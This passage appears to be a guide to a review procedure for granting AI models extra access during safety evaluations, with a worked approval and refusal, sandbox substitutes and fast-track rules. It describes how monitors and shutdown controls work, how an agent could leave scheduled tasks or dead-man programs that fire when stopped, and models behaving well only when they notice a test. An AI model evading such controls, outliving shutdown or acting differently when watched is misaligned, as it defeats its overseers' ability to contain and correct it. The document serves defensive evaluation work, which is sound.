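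The highest level of access needs the most precise limits. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, advises testers to use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke. The account should exist only for the test, so that cancelling it affects nothing else.

### A grant from request to repeat

The procedure has nine steps, and somebody already does something like each of them.

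| Step | What happens | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the question | The evaluator names the decision that the answer would inform | Decision theorists value information this way |
| 2. Try a substitute | She uses the least risky help that could answer the question | European security testers get help only if they have no reasonable alternative |
| 3. Ask someone outside the team | A reviewer approves, amends or refuses the request | Biosafety committees review changes to experiments |
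| 4. Verify the new configuration | A colleague tests what the model can and can't reach | Anthropic checks before every evaluation; Lu proposes an independent verifier |
| 5. Limit the grant | It ends after a fixed number of runs or on a fixed date | The Australian Signals Directorate recommends short-lived credentials |
| 6. Watch live | A monitor can end the run | Anthropic requires this of its partners |
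| 7. Withdraw the access | The team closes the connection and looks for anything left running | Lu calls this coordinated shutdown |
| 8. Record the grant | The report lists it, with the results before and after | Security testers report every leg-up |
| 9. Repeat the key runs | The model starts afresh in a fixed configuration | Scientists separate exploration from confirmation |

In the first two steps, the evaluator has to work out what the access is for. Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether an affordance is necessary for the task and limiting permissions to the minimum. Here "the task" should mean answering the evaluator's question, because a model might need the internet to finish an assignment that the evaluator could replace with a safer one.

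The reviewer in the third step must be able to refuse without being penalized. AISI's sandboxing toolkit already supports case-by-case decisions made jointly by senior responsible owners, who are accountable for the risk, and technical leads. They are a good pair for this review, provided neither is running the study. For an unreleased model, the developer should also agree.

Reading the settings is not enough to verify that a control works. Lu's verifier checks an independently collected record of network traffic to see whether a control blocked a test connection. After a grant, the colleague should test that the model's sandbox can reach the approved site and still can't reach anything else. The colleague should also update the prompt and the monitor's instructions, so that the evaluator can't widen the scope alone.

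Evaluators should normally start a new run when they give a model more access. If a connection appears in the middle of a run, the model may take it as a hint, and nobody can verify the configuration while the model is using it.

During the run, the monitor's findings should go to people and not to the model. Lu calls this silent monitoring. A model that receives warnings can learn what the evaluators are watching for. Blocking an action also reveals information, because the model sees that the action failed. Anthropic's classifier partly avoids this by ending the task as soon as it blocks an action, so the model can't try a different approach in that run.

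Withdrawing access is hard because, as Lu explains, an agent may have passed work to another agent, scheduled a task for later, or written a program that starts something when the agent stops sending it a signal. Turning off the agent first would trigger that program. The team therefore needs a list of everything the agent has started, stored where the agent can't edit it, and has to cancel those tasks in the right order. The Australian guidance says to test emergency shutdown procedures. This is sensible because a team that first tries its procedure in an emergency may only then discover a missing step.

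Anyone on the project may immediately tighten the conditions by closing a connection, pausing a run or ending it. Only the reviewer may approve loosening them, which includes reopening a connection after a false alarm. In European bank tests, only the head of the control team can suspend a test. An AI evaluation should let more people do so because an unnecessary pause usually just wastes some computing time, while delaying a necessary one may affect someone outside the project. The evaluator should mark any run tightened midway, because its conditions changed too.

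Planned grants can go through the first three steps before the study begins. For example, if the plan allows a package copy after three failures, the team only has to verify and monitor it then. A grant prompted by curiosity goes through all nine steps. Nobody can approve accidental access after the fact. The team ends the affected runs, treats the event as an incident, and submits a new request if it wants to keep the access.

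### One approval and one refusal

In the running example, the evaluator has eight failed runs, all of which stopped at the same download. She submits two requests.

AI Engineer, a resource for people who build AI software, has a useful pattern for writing the protocol. It recommends describing isolation as enforceable claims, such as what may enter the sandbox, what may leave, what survives afterwards and what happens if isolation fails. Each claim comes with the evidence required to support it, and "We use a virtual machine" would not be enough for any of them.

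| Field | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the model finish the range if it can install the missing tool? | What will the model do with the internet? |
| Decision it would inform | Whether to release the model with stricter safeguards | None named |
| Who had the idea | The evaluator, after reading the transcripts | The same |
| Change of rung | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Smaller help already tried | Told the model which tools were installed; two more runs failed | None |
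| What may enter the sandbox | A copy of 300 packages, with others fetched on demand | Anything online |
| What may leave | Nothing | Anything |
| If isolation fails | The outer boundary still blocks the internet | There is no isolation from the internet |
| Length of the grant | 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens, ending on Friday | Until the team understands the behaviour |
| Evidence of verification | Test connections, with a traffic record from outside the sandbox | None |
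| Stop conditions | Any outside traffic, an attack on the package machine, or loss of monitoring | If anything looks wrong |
| What survives | Transcripts and settings; the team deletes the sandbox | Unknown |
| Decision | Approved, without packages fetched on demand | Refused |

The reviewer notices that Request A contradicts itself, because a machine that fetches packages on demand sends requests out of the sandbox. He deletes the on-demand fetching and approves the rest. He also asks the people who built the range whether they had left the tool out deliberately. They hadn't, so the copy fits what they meant to test.

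A colleague checks that the sandbox can install a package from the copy but can't reach the original site. The evaluator then makes ten exploratory runs, and the model finishes the range in four of them, which shows that it can do so with common tools.

To find out how much the tool matters, she keeps both configurations fixed and makes 20 fresh runs, ten with the copy and ten without. The model succeeds five times with the copy and never without it. If the copy made no difference, all five successes would be in the runs with the copy only about 1.6% of the time (252 of the 15,504 ways to choose five runs from 20). The estimated success rate with the copy is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 76%. That interval is wide, but the developer may need to know only that the model can finish the range at all.

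Request B is easy to refuse as written. She hasn't named a decision that the test would inform, set a limit on the access, or tried a substitute, and the people exposed to the model haven't consented. The result of Request A weakens the case further because it already gives the developer enough reason to adopt stricter safeguards, whatever the model would do online.

The refusal should include what could change the answer. Suppose she wants to know whether customers can safely let the model use the web unsupervised. That question bears on a real decision, and the reviewer suggests first testing the model on a simulated code-hosting site with a simulated maintainer. If the simulation leaves the question open, she can apply again with a tested monitor and a fixed number of runs. Until then, her report should say that the team hasn't tested the model with live access.

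### Substitutes for the live internet

The evaluator's choice of substitute depends on which part of the internet matters to her question.

| Substitute | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror (a local copy) | Real software that the model can install | Anything nobody copied |
| Recorded websites | Real pages, identical in every run | Logins, replies and new pages |
| Simulated services | Responses to what the model does | Details that the simulation gets wrong |
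| People who have agreed to take part | Human replies | The reactions of somebody who doesn't expect a test |

When a tool is missing, a package mirror is the most faithful of these options, because it holds the same files the model would have downloaded. It may be incomplete, so the evaluator should log the requests the mirror couldn't fulfil. If the model requested the same missing package in every failed run, she knows to add it next.

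Recorded websites can work on a large scale. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI's most advanced models now use a stored version of the web during training. This is good evidence that the method is practical, but it doesn't show that models behave the same way on a stored web as on the real one. A recording suits questions about finding information. It would help much less in testing whether a model sends false tips to the police, unless somebody also built a form that appeared to accept them.

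Simulated services can accept the form and reply. A language model can simulate the outside world. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) describes an early example, ToolEmu, in which GPT-4 simulated the output of tools from their descriptions. It also warns that such a "sandbox" provides no isolation. A model under test that can also run real commands still needs a real sandbox.

The best measurements of realism come from Ahlqvist and colleagues, who compared simulated transcripts with real ones. A perfect simulation would win about half of these comparisons. Ordinary simulations had win rates of 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. After a model criticised and revised each step of the simulation, the rates rose to 23%, 7% and 6%.

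These results are discouraging, but they probably exaggerate the problem. The models had a real transcript beside the simulated one and knew they were supposed to compare them. A model working in a simulation has neither advantage and may not be considering whether its environment is real.

Making a simulation more realistic can also make it drift from what the evaluator wants to test. This happened most with GPT-5.5, which critiqued its own simulations. Only about 9% of its critiques took the purpose of the test into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had Opus 4.8 write the critiques instead, in a small trial of ten scenarios, the simulations again tested what they were meant to test. An evaluator who uses this technique should therefore check that the simulation still contains the temptation she meant to study.

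She also has to choose how to use her computing budget. Longer tests with many branches brought out more concerning behaviour but were less realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branches won 18% of comparisons, while the revised simulations won 28%. The longer tests are better for finding out whether a model will ever attack a simulated stranger. Realism matters more if she suspects the model behaves well only because it has noticed the test.

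### Delay, missed capabilities and routine approval

A formal procedure takes time, and Irregular often has only 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation. The reviewer should therefore have a deadline, perhaps four hours, and the conditions should stay as they are if he doesn't answer by then. Four hours is about 8% of a 48-hour study, and the evaluator can continue with sealed runs while she waits. She can avoid most of the delay by listing likely grants in the study plan.

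An incident can cause a much longer delay. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July tests and didn't report that it could resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October. The eight weeks between the pause and that report equal more than 300 four-hour waits. However, a review wouldn't necessarily have prevented the incident, since nobody had to request internet access.

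Refusing extra access also carries a risk, because the team may miss a dangerous capability that the access would have revealed. No procedure can remove this risk, but the evaluator can reduce it by using substitutes for the refused access. She should also report refused requests along with the results, so that the developer knows which configurations remain untested. Otherwise, a cautious reviewer's refusals could make a model look safer than it is.

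Reviewers may also start approving everything. Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments, the tasks on which its models practise. Automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives, so the environments stayed in use too long. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing these warnings. By the spring of 2026, it was also creating environments faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

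Access reviews are a different job, but they could fail in the same way. One check is to plant a few requests that the reviewer should refuse. Suppose he handles 100 requests a year, five of them planted, and approves half of all requests without reading them properly. The chance that he wrongly approves at least one planted request is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. He should know that some requests are planted, and somebody has to make sure that nobody acts on one if he approves it. Anthropic's freeze is also a reason to review every standing permission from time to time. Permissions that expire quickly get this review automatically, because somebody has to request them again.

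### Teams without an independent reviewer

A three-person university group may have nobody outside the team who understands the sandbox. It could exchange reviewers with another group or, if it is testing an unreleased model, ask the developer's safety staff to review. Those staff may care about the result, so they aren't fully independent, but they are at least separate from the person who wants to see what happens next.

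Small teams also need help with the technical work. Lu proposes shared evaluation infrastructure, so that teams can reuse evidence about controls that others have tested and check only what differs in their own study. Some of this infrastructure is available. Besides its Inspect software, AISI released an Engineering Playbook in June 2026 that describes how it runs evaluations, and made parts of the supporting systems public. A team that copies a sandbox still has to check that the settings the original evidence depended on are unchanged.

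An AI system could check a request for gaps and contradictions, such as a sandbox that supposedly sends nothing out but fetches packages on demand. It shouldn't make the final decision on loosening conditions. Lu warns that agents supporting an evaluation may also behave unsafely, and that neither they nor the agents under test should be able to alter the controls. A copy of the model under test would be a particularly poor reviewer.

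If a team can't find an independent reviewer, it should stay on the first two rungs. It can still answer most questions about capability there, and it puts no outsiders at risk as long as containment holds.

### Where should the fast track end?

If even giving the model a calculator requires a full review, evaluators will soon resent the procedure or ignore it. NIH's draft biosafety policy lets one committee member approve a minor amendment and notify the others. AI evaluators could do the same, with one colleague approving a minor change in a few minutes.

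How much review a change needs should depend on what it could do, since even a one-line configuration change can give the model access to the whole internet. A change needs a full review if it lets something new cross the outer boundary, weakens a monitor or stop condition, or undermines any other reason the reviewer had for accepting the study. All other changes can go on the fast track.

| Change | Track | Reason |
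|---|---|---|
| Add a calculator to a sealed sandbox | Fast | It opens no route to the outside |
| Double the token budget in a sealed sandbox | Fast | The same, if the containment tests covered runs of that length |
| Double the budget of a run with live access | Full | The model has longer to affect outsiders |
| Supply a password that works only inside the range | Fast | Outsiders are no more exposed |
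| Add one website to the approved list | Full | It opens a new route out |
| Replace the model with a newer one | Full | The newer model may be better at escaping or more inclined to try |
| Switch off a monitor that gives false alarms | Full | The approval depended on it |

A change that adds little safety risk can still greatly affect the result. For example, a model given the password may skip the hardest part of the range. The colleague can approve this change quickly, but the evaluator still has to record it as a new configuration and report the runs that use it separately.

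She shouldn't decide which track applies, because someone impatient to see the next transcript will find it easy to call a change minor. The colleague decides instead and sends doubtful cases to the reviewer.

Several minor changes can also add up to a major one, so the colleague should assess the whole configuration each time. After perhaps three fast-track changes, the next should go to the reviewer, however small.
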